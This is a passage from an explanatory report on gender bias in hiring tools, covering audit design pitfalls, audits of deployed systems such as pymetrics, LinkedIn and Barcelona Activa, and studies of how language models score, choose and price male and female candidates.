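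The order of the candidates mattered more than their gender in Rozado's test. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time and the woman 56.9% of the time. An auditor who always listed the woman first would have mistaken much of the order effect for a preference for women. Labels can have a similar effect. With the names hidden, the models chose "Candidate A" over "Candidate B" by 52.3% to 47.7%. Auditors can correct for both effects by running every comparison twice, swapping the candidates' positions and labels the second time.

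Many auditors have a language model write the résumés, which gives them full control over the content. But these résumés may be tidier and more alike than real ones. Models also tend to favour text they wrote, according to research that *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites. If a model is choosing between a résumé it wrote and one another model wrote, this preference may determine its choice regardless of the candidates' names, and the audit would then understate the effect of gender.

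When auditors change the name on a real résumé, other details can contradict the new one. Before swapping names, Gaebler and colleagues removed mentions of husbands, wives and parenthood, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities. They then asked the models to identify the applicants' gender from the altered résumés, and in most cases the answers matched the intended gender more than 90% of the time. Without such a check, a finding of no bias could mean that the model didn't pick up the signal.

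A first name may suggest race, class, age or nationality as well as gender, so a difference between one woman's name and one man's may reflect any of these. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are common among Black Americans but were not recognised as such by many people. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and gender, and found no significant differences between names within a group. Wang and colleagues used a gender field instead of names. This isolates gender better, but US résumés rarely include such a field. In Rozado's test, adding one raised the share of choices that went to women from 56.9% to 58.9%.

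Including a version of the résumé with no name or gender helps auditors see which group a tool is treating differently. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names and found that one Gemini model gave weak résumés lower scores when they had a name, whether it was a woman's or a man's. A DeepSeek model raised the score of a human resources résumé only when the name was a woman's. Without the nameless version, an auditor could not have distinguished this bonus for women from a penalty for men.

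The quality of the résumés can also hide a gap. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so in most pairs both versions passed and the name made no difference. Bertrand and Mullainathan had the opposite problem, since 83% of the advertisements they answered led to no callbacks. Auditors need candidates near the cutoff, where a name can change the decision.

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) first confirmed that the models could tell strong candidates from weak ones, then deliberately weakened the candidates. In three current models, race and gender bias stayed very small whether or not the candidates had been weakened. The models seemed to prefer older-looking candidates, but mostly because the résumés the researchers built gave those candidates more experience.

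### What paired audits miss in real applicant pools

Suppose an auditor submits Joanna's application twice, once under her own name and once as John Pryce, but keeps the women's college and the softball team in both. If the tool marks down both details, the two versions lose the same number of points and the audit misses the penalty. That penalty still lowers Joanna's rank against real male applicants, few of whom went to a women's college. Changing those details too would make the test more sensitive, but the applications would then differ in more than gender, since one college may be better than the other.

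A vendor can pass a name-swap audit perfectly by deleting names before scoring. But when Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from real teaching applications, the impact ratios barely changed.

A paired audit also can't show how many people a bias affects. The same preference for men might change one decision in 50 among an auditor's résumés and one in 10 among an employer's applicants, if more of those applicants score close to the cutoff. Kline and colleagues add that an audit can miss bias against people whose qualifications fall outside the range it tests, and bias that appears only at later stages of hiring.

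## What have audits of hiring tools in real use found?

One of the largest audits of a hiring tool in real use covers pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records for December 2018 to December 2022, which contain 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions. Their main findings concern race. Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. US guidelines apply the rule job by job, so the researchers also tested each position separately. The tool had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, and those positions received 25.9% of applications from Black people.

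The overall figures looked better because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, as with the tool that favoured women for nursing and men for engineering. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said the pymetrics data roughly followed this pattern (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

The researchers put their gender results in an appendix because the disparities were much smaller. The table shows how often the tool recommended each group, how many positions had an adverse impact on that group, and what share of the group's applications went to those positions.

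| Group | Selection rate | Positions with adverse impact | Share of applications sent to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55.1% | 17 (1.75%) | 0.56% |
| Men | 55.7% | 1 (0.10%) | 0.02% |
| Asian applicants | 53.3% | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black applicants | 52.5% | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 56 (8.48%) | 43.84% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 71 (9.67%) | 35.43% |

If the tool had recommended women as often as men for the 17 positions, another 1,218 applications would have passed. Black women sent the largest share of their applications to positions that disadvantaged them, but race seems to explain most of this, because the tool recommended them slightly more often than Black men. Asian applicants had the widest gender gap of any racial group, with recommendation rates of 51.9% for women and 54.1% for men.

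These results are only partly reassuring about gender. Gender was missing for about half of the applicants, and many positions had too few applicants for a fair test. With 30 women, 30 men and a pass rate near one half, a gap would have to be about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues break down the race results by occupation but not the gender results, so it is unclear whether the 17 positions were in jobs that men dominate. The tool also used games rather than résumés or photographs, so the results may not hold for programs that process whole applications.

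In the same data, one vendor screened applicants for many employers, and 4% of people who applied to ten positions failed at all ten, more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent. In Kline and colleagues' earlier experiment, 108 companies made their own decisions, and repeated rejections were about as common as expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 models. Nobody failed every model, but a typical applicant would need to apply to about 25 positions to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. If one model gave lower scores to a style of play more common among women, similar models probably would too.

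### Freelance sites that show photographs

In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) measured gender gaps on two hiring platforms. In late 2015, they collected the profiles of all 3,707 workers on TaskRabbit, where customers hire people for household jobs, and of 9,788 workers on Fiverr, which sells online services such as logo design. Neither site gave workers' gender or race, so the researchers paid people to judge both from the profile photographs. Two judges agreed on 88% of the TaskRabbit pictures and 85% of the Fiverr ones. This method may get a worker's gender wrong, but it approximates what a customer would assume.

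TaskRabbit showed customers who searched for help a ranked list of workers with their photographs. Workers' perceived gender and race both correlated with their rank, although the disadvantaged group varied by city. Mic's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers* reports that white men had an average rank of 6.5 out of 15 and Black men 7.4, while Black and Asian women ranked higher than white women. The researchers found no link between rank and either trait on Fiverr.

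Customers on TaskRabbit also left 10% fewer reviews for white women than for white men, after the researchers controlled for completed tasks, ratings, recent activity and time on the site. Ratings there did not differ significantly by gender. On Fiverr, women's review counts did not differ significantly from men's, and their ratings were slightly higher.

These results would fit a ranking that uses customer feedback, since women lagged in reviews only on the site where gender also correlated with rank. But the researchers could not see how either site ordered its workers, and they had no data on who got hired. They also caution that customers may prefer workers who live nearby, which could look like a preference for one race. Because the findings describe two sites in 2015, they are better evidence that photographs and reviews can enter a ranking together than of the size of the effect today.

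### Résumé search engines and LinkedIn

Recruiters can also search for candidates who have not applied. In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied the search tools of Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. According to beSpacific, they searched for 35 job titles in 20 US cities and gathered data on 855,000 candidates. They inferred each candidate's gender and recorded features such as experience, education, and how well the candidate's job title and skills matched the search. They found gender disparities in the rankings. They also tested for indirect discrimination, in which a ranking disadvantages a group through other features.

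In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) ran a similar audit on LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. They collected about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches, some for a job title in the New York area and others built from the requirements of real vacancies. They inferred gender from first names. Two of the researchers labelled 5,700 profiles by hand, and their labels matched the inferred ones 95% of the time.

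In nearly every search based on a vacancy, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 places (the first page of results) than of all the candidates the search returned. The gap had almost disappeared by places 75 to 100. A recruiter who reads four pages would therefore see roughly the expected number of women, but one who stops after the first page would see too few.

LinkedIn had published its own results in 2019, using a measure called skew:

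skew = ln(group's share of the first k places ÷ group's share of all matching candidates)

A skew of 0 means the group has its expected share. LinkedIn reported that, after it added a step to rebalance the list, the average skew of the worst-off group in the first 100 places improved from −0.259 to −0.011, or from 77% of the group's expected share to 99%. The outside audit's results are broadly similar for the first 100 places. They conflict with LinkedIn's for the first page, because LinkedIn also reported values close to zero for the first 25 places.

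Part of the gap at the top of the list may be unavoidable. LinkedIn's rule allows a group to fall short by less than one person at any point in the list, so if 30% of the matching candidates are women, the first three places can all go to men. The researchers also used a cheaper version of the tool that hides candidates outside the searcher's network, and LinkedIn may have balanced the list with those people included. But recruiters with the cheaper version can't see or contact the hidden candidates either.

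Behzad and colleagues found no relationship between the size of the skew and women's share of the matching candidates. An occupation-linked gap would make women's shortfall worse in searches that returned mostly men, and they saw no such pattern. But they could measure skew reliably in only 12 searches, so they could have missed a moderate relationship.

### Shortlists at a public job agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of Barcelona's job agency, Barcelona Activa, did find an occupation-linked gap. The agency finds candidates for employers through a commercial platform called TalentClue. A staff member chooses filters and keywords, the platform returns a list of profiles, and the staff member picks a shortlist. The filters include sex and age, and the agency doesn't record when staff use them. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between September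 2017 and September 2022.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists in some sectors were less balanced. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Their share also fell in industry and metallurgy, energy, and logistics and trading. In healthcare, where women were already 70.7% of matched candidates, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points. The other 15 sectors showed no significant change.

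These shares can be converted into an impact ratio. If r is women's selection rate divided by men's, then shortlisting multiplies the ratio of women to men by r. In real estate and architecture:

r = (14.6 ÷ 85.4) ÷ (27.0 ÷ 73.0) ≈ 0.46

A matched woman was thus less than half as likely as a matched man to reach the shortlist. In healthcare, the same calculation gives women a ratio of about 1.28, so the impact ratio for men was about 0.78. Both impact ratios fall below the four-fifths threshold. The first disadvantages women and the second disadvantages men, in line with occupational stereotypes.

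Women were also shortlisted less often than men for full-time jobs (9.0% compared with 11.9%), but slightly more often for part-time jobs (12.1% compared with 11.7%). These figures pool all sectors, so they may partly reflect which sectors offer full-time work. Galdón-Clavell also compared pay within each sector, which reduces this problem. In 15 of 20 sectors, the vacancies matched to women had a lower average minimum salary than those matched to men, and 12 of those gaps were statistically significant. The largest gap was €2,012, in internet and technology.

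Candidates who gave their gender as non-binary or other fared worst. Only 3.5% reached a shortlist, compared with 11.9% of men, and the agency forwarded none of them to employers. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were only 285 such records.

The overall gap between women and men narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates roughly halved for everyone over the same period, perhaps because more people were applying for each vacancy. This makes it hard to tell whether the process became fairer.

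Nobody can tell how much of the pattern came from the software, because the vendor did not disclose how TalentClue matches and ranks people and the agency did not record the keywords its staff chose. The data also contain no skills or work experience, so men on the real estate lists may have been better qualified on average. Gender was missing from 24% of records. The audit is strong evidence that shortlists moved towards the gender associated with the sector, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

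### The jobs that Chinese boards recommend

A paired audit can identify the cause because the candidates are identical except for the trait being tested. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, ran one on China's four largest job boards, which together have more than 100 million active job seekers a month. The audit tested how the boards rank jobs for workers, not how they rank candidates for employers. These rankings still affect who gets hired, because a woman is unlikely to apply for a job she never sees.

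Between July 2020 and April 2021, Zhang and Kuhn created 2,240 fictitious profiles on four job boards, in pairs that differed only in gender and in a first name chosen to match it. All four boards required applicants to declare themselves male or female. The profiles covered 35 types of job in four cities, at two levels of experience, and received 177,320 recommendations.

On average, 87.6% of the advertisements shown to the man and the woman in a pair were the same. Jobs shown only to the man paid 1.5% more than jobs shown only to the woman, required 0.17 more years of experience, and were 2.7 percentage points more likely to be at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Across all recommendations, including the shared ones, the pay gap was 0.2%.

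The wording differed more than the pay. Zhang and Kuhn found that 36 of the 172 most common words and phrases in the advertisements were significantly more frequent in jobs shown only to women, and 22 were significantly more frequent in jobs shown only to men. The table gives some examples.

| Topic | More common in jobs shown only to women | More common in jobs shown only to men |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Listening, writing, administrative tasks | Leadership, decision-making, supervision |
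| Hours | Eight-hour days, flexible schedules | Overtime, night work, long travel |
| Benefits | Maternity leave, parental leave | Commission, stock, free meals |
| Personality and looks | Patient, careful, facial features, figure | Entrepreneurial, able to work under pressure |

The researchers used published word lists, two surveys and ChatGPT to judge whether people associate each word with women or men, and added up the scores of the words in each advertisement. Jobs shown only to women scored 0.58 standard deviations higher for female wording than jobs shown only to men. When advertisements shown to both were included, the gap was 0.07. The corresponding gaps in male wording were smaller, at 0.13 and 0.016.

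The boards must have used gender itself. The researchers collected the first recommendations as soon as they published each pair of profiles, before the fictitious workers had applied for anything or recruiters had reacted to them, and most of the gaps were already there. The two profiles differed only in declared gender and name, and the algorithm did not need to infer gender from the name because the form stated it. Chinese law permits job boards to use gender in this way.

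The stereotyping grew over the experiment, in which the fictitious workers applied for the top ten recommended jobs three times, two weeks apart. The gap in female wording rose from just over 0.04 standard deviations to more than 0.10, while the gaps in pay, experience and company size showed no significant trend. Real applicants may ignore recommendations that don't suit them, and the boards might then recommend different jobs.

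Most of the effects were small, but the design limited how large they could be, because both profiles in a pair had the same job and were looking for another in the same narrow field. The audit could detect the boards steering a woman software engineer towards engineering jobs with shorter hours, but it was unlikely to detect them steering women out of engineering altogether.

### Why independent audits are rare

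Vendors decide who can examine their records. The agreement that Bommasani and colleagues signed with pymetrics gave the firm 30 days to review a draft and remove confidential information, but did not let it block publication. Either side could end the agreement on 30 days' notice. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it when the agreement expired, so other researchers cannot easily check the results.

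Auditors who work without a vendor's help face other obstacles. LinkedIn sells the full version of its recruiting tool only to established companies, after a meeting with a representative, for many thousands of dollars a year. Behzad and colleagues used the $170-a-month version without LinkedIn's permission, and it showed them at most 1,000 candidates per search. TaskRabbit and Fiverr prohibited automated data collection in their terms of service, but Hannák and colleagues did it anyway because they considered such audits necessary to protect civil rights. Some of the Chinese job boards blocked accounts that looked suspicious.

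Even an employer may know little about the tool it uses, as in Barcelona. Reviewers comparing vendors often have only public statements to go on. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues narrowed a list of 322 recruiting companies to 18 vendors of assessments. They found that the vendors varied widely in how they validated their products and in how much attention they paid to adverse impact.

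Missing gender data also make audits less reliable. Auditors who infer gender from names or faces will mislabel some people, and random errors make gaps between women and men look smaller. If a list has equal numbers of women and men and 5% of each group is mislabeled, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 9. Missing records are harder to correct for because people who leave the gender question blank may differ from those who answer it.

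Vendors can avoid many of these problems when they run or fund an audit, and their results can be accurate. The pymetrics researchers reported in 2023 that selection rates for many groups did not differ enough to prompt scrutiny under US law. Bommasani and colleagues found similar overall rates, but the earlier analysis was misleading because it pooled applications across employers and positions, which hid gaps between groups.

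In a 2021 study funded by pymetrics, outside academics examined seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues had data on 555 models but could not see how they were built. However, the pymetrics study covered far fewer models, and a constraint that works on the training data can fail when different people apply. Vendor-funded audits are therefore more useful for learning how a tool was made, and independent audits for learning what happened to applicants, especially if the vendor has no say in which comparisons the researchers make.

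Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make vendors less willing to share data or collect information on race and gender. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

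## Do language models favour men, women, or the gender that fits the job?

Most chat models released since 2024 slightly favour a woman over a man with the same résumé, and this preference tends to be stronger in jobs held mostly by women. But some models of the same generation recommend men far more often when the prompt contains a job advertisement and no résumé, and several estimate higher salaries for men. Audits have produced opposite results largely because they test models on different tasks, although this doesn't explain a few disagreements between audits of the same model.

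### The average gap

In Rozado's forced-choice test, models picked the woman in 56.9% of pairs. The test used ten résumés and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions, written by 13 models. All 22 models that chose between candidates, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1, picked women significantly more often than men. Neither larger models nor models that do extra reasoning before answering were less biased.

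The names must have caused the preference for women, because each résumé carried a woman's name as often as a man's. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and each label stood for men and women equally often, the models chose both genders equally often. Adding a gender field widened women's lead. When only one candidate had pronouns beside the name, that candidate won 53.0% of the time, and the pronouns helped both men with "he/him" and women with "she/her".

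The phone-interview test by Gao and colleagues, which used 6,007 real entry-level jobs in the United States, is closer to a first screening. The table shows the gender gap for each of the 13 models. Positive numbers favour women.

| Model | Release year | Candidates invited | Gap, women minus men (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | −1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | +5.80 |
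| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 57% | +1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 35% | +0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 51% | +0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 45% | +0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 45% | +0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 46% | +2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | +0.41 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 2026 | 49% | +0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 81% | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | +0.18 |
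| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | +0.67 |

Ten of the twelve models from 2024 onwards favoured women, most of them by less than one point. Gemma's gap is too small to remain significant after a correction for testing many models. Claude 3 Haiku's gap was much larger, at 5.8 points. Because it invited few candidates, roughly 28% of women and 22% of men, that gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.79, which is just below the four-fifths threshold and disadvantages men.

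Like Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini reacted to the names despite its near-zero gap. It gave the man and the woman different answers in about 7% of pairs.

### Did newer models reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models went from favouring men in 2023 to favouring women in 2024, and that the company's 2026 model shows no significant gap. Among Anthropic's models, the advantage for women shrank from 5.80 points to 0.41. The researchers suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and then became more precise. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and suspected that post-training was the cause. Neither team compared the same model before and after post-training, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

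The evidence for the first half of the reversal comes from a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and other audits of GPT-3.5 had conflicting results. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were the most biased of the ten models they tested, and that both favoured women in healthcare, finance and construction. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the same two models and other common ones in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. In their summary for VoxDev, *AI in hiring*, they report that leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men.

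Audits have reached conflicting results even when they tested the same version of a model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the same dated release of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found neither.

The evidence that models from 2024 and 2025 favour women is much stronger than the evidence that older models favoured men, because several teams found the preference for women with different résumés, prompts and scales. It is too early to say that the gap has closed. GPT-5.4-mini shows no gap, but GLM-5.1, released a month later by a different developer, favours women by about as much as some models from 2024.

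Averages for women and men can also hide differences within each group. If a model marks down Black men in particular, as An and colleagues found, they may account for most of the gender gap while white men lose little or nothing.

### The order of the candidates

A recruiter who pastes the résumés of Joanna Pryce and the otherwise identical John into a chatbot has to put one of them first. In Rozado's test, 21 of the 22 models favoured the candidate listed first. The exception, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, favoured the second. The first candidate's overall share of 63.5% is 13.5 points above an even split. Women were first in half of the comparisons, so the two effects can be combined:

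woman listed first: 56.9% + 13.5% = 70.4%

woman listed second: 56.9% − 13.5% = 43.4%

On average, Joanna would beat John about 70% of the time if the recruiter pasted her résumé first, but would lose more often than she won if it came second. Although the models prefer women on average, the order of the résumés can outweigh that preference in any one comparison.

Order had an even larger effect in *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025). The researchers asked six open models whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" for each of 332,044 jobs advertised on an Indian government portal. The prompt described the two as equally qualified and included no résumés. The researchers then asked again with "Mr." and "Ms." in reverse order. The first two columns of figures show how often each model recommended the woman in each order when it chose someone, and the last column averages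 them to cancel the effect of order.

| Model (all 2024) | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi conclude that most models tend to favour men. In the original order, however, only three of the six did, and one of those was Ministral, whose answer depended almost entirely on the order. On average, three models favoured women, one was balanced and two favoured men. Llama 3.1, which the researchers used for most of their detailed analysis, was the most stable model and also refused to choose most often, for about 6% of the advertisements.

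### The occupation-linked gap

Rozado's correlation of 0.48 means that women's share of a profession accounts for about 23% (0.48 squared) of the variation in how often the models chose the woman. The models chose women more often than men in all 70 professions, although the gap tended to be smaller in male-dominated ones and was not statistically significant for carpenters.

A similar pattern appears in GPT-4o's scores for Mexican résumés. In *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) generated résumés for six occupations using common Mexican names, well-known employers and real universities. GPT-4o scored 2,350 résumés per occupation from 1 to 10, in groups of ten. They then changed each candidate's first name and stated gender, reshuffled the groups and had the model score the résumés again.

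Half of the résumés had a woman's name in the first round and half had a man's. Averaging the changes in the two halves cancels any general rise or fall in scores between rounds. The table shows that average and women's share of the top 2% of candidates in the first round.

| Occupation | Women's advantage (points out of 10) | Women's share of the top 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Primary school teacher | +0.27 | 59.6% |
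| Nurse | +0.25 | 74.5% |
| Cleaning supervisor | +0.14 | 66.0% |
| Chief financial officer | +0.09 | 59.6% |
| Software developer | +0.08 | 48.9% |
| Truck driver | −0.04 | 46.8% |

Women gained most in teaching and nursing, less in finance and software, and nothing in truck driving. The advantages were small on a ten-point scale, but a recruiter who interviews only the highest-scoring few of several hundred applicants might still notice them. Women made up about half of the nursing candidates but three-quarters of the top 2%, although that group has only 47 résumés, so the exact share is uncertain.

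Wang and colleagues found the strongest bias against men in healthcare, which fits the same pattern. Six of their ten models significantly favoured women in healthcare, but six also significantly favoured women in finance, so the industry's gender make-up can't be the only influence. Rozado also cites a 2024 audit by Lippens that found ChatGPT's gender bias mainly in jobs unusual for the candidate's gender.

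The wording of a job advertisement may create part of the link between gender and job. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Kitahara and Yamaguchi of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit wrote 20 job advertisements in agentic language, with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 in communal language, with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Six small open models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a man and to a woman with the same qualifications.

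Women scored lower than men on average for the agentic advertisements (6.72 against 6.85) and higher for the communal ones (7.53 against 7.11). The two sets also had different job titles, such as "Senior Sales Strategist" and "Patient Care Coordinator", so the researchers tested the titles and descriptions separately. The description alone still lowered women's scores in the agentic set by 0.69 points, while the title alone made no significant difference.

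The result suggests that an employer could change how a model ranks women by rewriting the advertisement for the same job. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report a significant change for women and a non-significant one for men, but these separate tests don't establish that the two changes differ.

### Recommendations without a résumé

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found stereotyped choices in a much larger range of advertisements. Llama 3.1 recommended the woman for 31.2% of jobs in construction and extraction and 49.8% in personal care and service. Its choices correlated with how often Indian employers explicitly asked for women, at 0.84 across broad occupational groups and 0.48 across detailed occupations. Only about 2% of advertisements stated a preferred gender, and the pattern remained after the researchers excluded those advertisements.

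The wording of the advertisement also affected the recommendations. Llama 3.1 was 7.6 percentage points more likely to recommend the woman if an advertisement asked for career counselling skills, and 5.6 points more likely if it asked for writing. Software development, computer hardware and accounting skills made it more likely to recommend the man. Flexible hours and remote work favoured the woman, while travel and night shifts favoured the man, much as they did when Chinese job boards recommended jobs to realistic profiles.

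To compare the models fairly, the researchers adjusted each one's cutoff so that it recommended women for half of the jobs. They measured occupational segregation with the dissimilarity index, which is the share of women's recommendations that would have to move to other occupations to match the distribution of men's. The index ranged from about 21% for Granite and Qwen to 38% for Gemma.

At the same cutoff, five of the six models recommended women for lower-paid jobs. The pay gap was about 9% for Granite and Llama 3.1, 13% for Qwen, 48% for Gemma and 57% for Ministral. Llama 3 recommended women for jobs that paid about 16% more. These figures depend heavily on the adjustment, since before it three models recommended women for lower-paid jobs, two for better-paid jobs, and Qwen showed no difference.

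For Llama 3.1, the pay gap disappeared when the researchers compared jobs in the same occupation and Indian state with similar requirements and hours, so the gap arose because the model steered women towards different kinds of work. Because the model preferred men on average, it chose the woman only half the time even in personal care, its most favourable field for women. The models Rozado tested, by contrast, preferred women even in men's jobs.

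Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, gave GPT-5 (2025) 114 Italian job advertisements from LinkedIn and asked it to describe the ideal candidate for each, including whether that person was male or female. GPT-5 described a man for 81 advertisements and a woman for 33. Every ideal candidate in human resources was a woman, and every one in operations, technical work and manufacturing was a man.

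The team also tested the other direction, describing 24 Italian graduates, half of them women, and asking GPT-5 three times to suggest a job for each. The suggested jobs didn't differ significantly by gender, but with only 72 answers, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The few human resources suggestions went to women over men by five to one.

A model that favours women when it compares complete résumés can therefore still describe a man when given only the job. These prompts measure which gender a model associates with a job, which matters if a recruiter asks a chatbot to profile the ideal candidate and then searches for people who match. They are poor evidence of how the model would score Joanna's application.

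### Salaries and descriptions

Employers might use models to set pay as well as to select candidates. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 realistic résumés from 24 occupational categories. Each résumé came in twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. The models played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert trained in fairness.

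The average salary was higher for the men's versions in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, and from $756 to $2,715 a year. The fairness-trained role did not consistently reduce it. When the researchers told the models to base the salary on the name alone, the gap widened in eight of the ten combinations, although this instruction practically encourages the models to use gender.

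Besides names and pronouns, the versions differed in their adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Each also had a gendered phrase about leadership and a sentence about colleagues. To separate the effect of these descriptions from that of the names and pronouns, Keita and colleagues crossed the two in 300 résumés, so that some women had the men's descriptions and some men had the women's. They ran this test on four models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available.

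With the name, title and pronouns held constant, masculine wording in the description raised the salary estimate by 1.03% to 2.85% in all eight combinations of model and role. With the wording held constant, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in the ordinary recruiter role by 1.19% for Mistral, 1.33% for Llama and 1.47% for DeepSeek, but had no significant effect for GPT-4o-mini. In the senior role, the effect was significant only for Llama, at 1.99%. Where the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the total gap.

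GPT-5 also described Ullasci and colleagues' invented graduates in gendered terms. It used adjectives about relationships and emotions, such as "empathetic", 27 times for women and 11 times for men, and adjectives about leadership and influence 13 times for women and 25 times for men. If a chatbot puts words like these into Joanna's résumé, another model might estimate a lower salary for her than for John even if it gives no weight to her name.

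Keita and colleagues also asked the models to suggest ten jobs for each candidate and write a short recommendation. The first job listed was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men than for women, possibly because the men's résumés contained leadership phrases such as "senior manager". The recommendations used warmer adjectives for women, but much of this difference came from the models repeating words already in the résumés.

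A model can also write weaker résumés for women before any ranking takes place. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that online media portray women as younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women at work. They then tested ChatGPT for the same distortion. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, they had it write résumés for 54 occupations under 16 women's and 16 men's names, almost 17,300 résumés for each gender, and score each one from 1 to 100.

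Walsh reports in an article for the University of California that ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger on average, gave them less work experience, and then scored their résumés lower than the men's. This is compatible with Rozado's result, because a model could prefer a woman when two résumés are identical and still rank her lower when it has given her less experience. The résumés were not matched, so the difference in experience alone could explain the lower scores.

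### What explains the disagreements

The table sets the main audits side by side.

| Study | Models (release years) | Task | Average gap | Occupation-linked gap or other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | 22 models (2024–2025) | Choose between two résumés | Women chosen 56.9% of the time; negligible gap when scored separately | Correlation of 0.48 with women's share of the job |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 models (2023–2026) | Invite one candidate or not | Men ahead by 1.92 points in the 2023 model; women ahead by 0.18 to 5.80 in ten of twelve later ones | No breakdown by occupation |
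| Wang and colleagues | Ten models (2023–2024) | Score one résumé | Women ranked higher in at least one industry by seven models | Strongest in healthcare |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and others (2023–2024) | Score one résumé | Women ahead | Black men at a disadvantage |
| Cruz and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | Score résumés in groups of ten | Women ahead in five of six jobs | Largest in teaching and nursing, absent in truck driving |
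| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Six small open models (2024–2025) | Rate how well a job suits a candidate | Depends on the advertisement | Women behind with agentic wording, ahead with communal wording |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Six open models (2024) | Choose "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" from an advertisement | From 18% to 93% women, averaged over both orders | Fewer women in construction, more in personal care |
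| Ullasci and colleagues | GPT-5 (2025) | Describe the ideal candidate | 71% men | All women in HR, all men in technical operations |
| Keita and colleagues | Five models (2023–2024) | Estimate a salary | Men ahead by 0.98% to 2.82% | Men's first suggested job slightly more often managerial |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | ChatGPT (study published in 2025) | Write résumés, then score them | Men ahead | Women younger and less experienced |

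Rozado's results and those of Gao and colleagues are closer than they look, because a forced choice reveals slight preferences that a yes-or-no decision often hides. Among the twelve models from 2024 onwards that Gao and colleagues tested, the name changed the decision in about 7% of pairs. Those decisions favoured the woman 58% of the time, close to the 56.9% in Rozado's test. The two audits may be measuring much the same preference, although they used different prompts and résumés.

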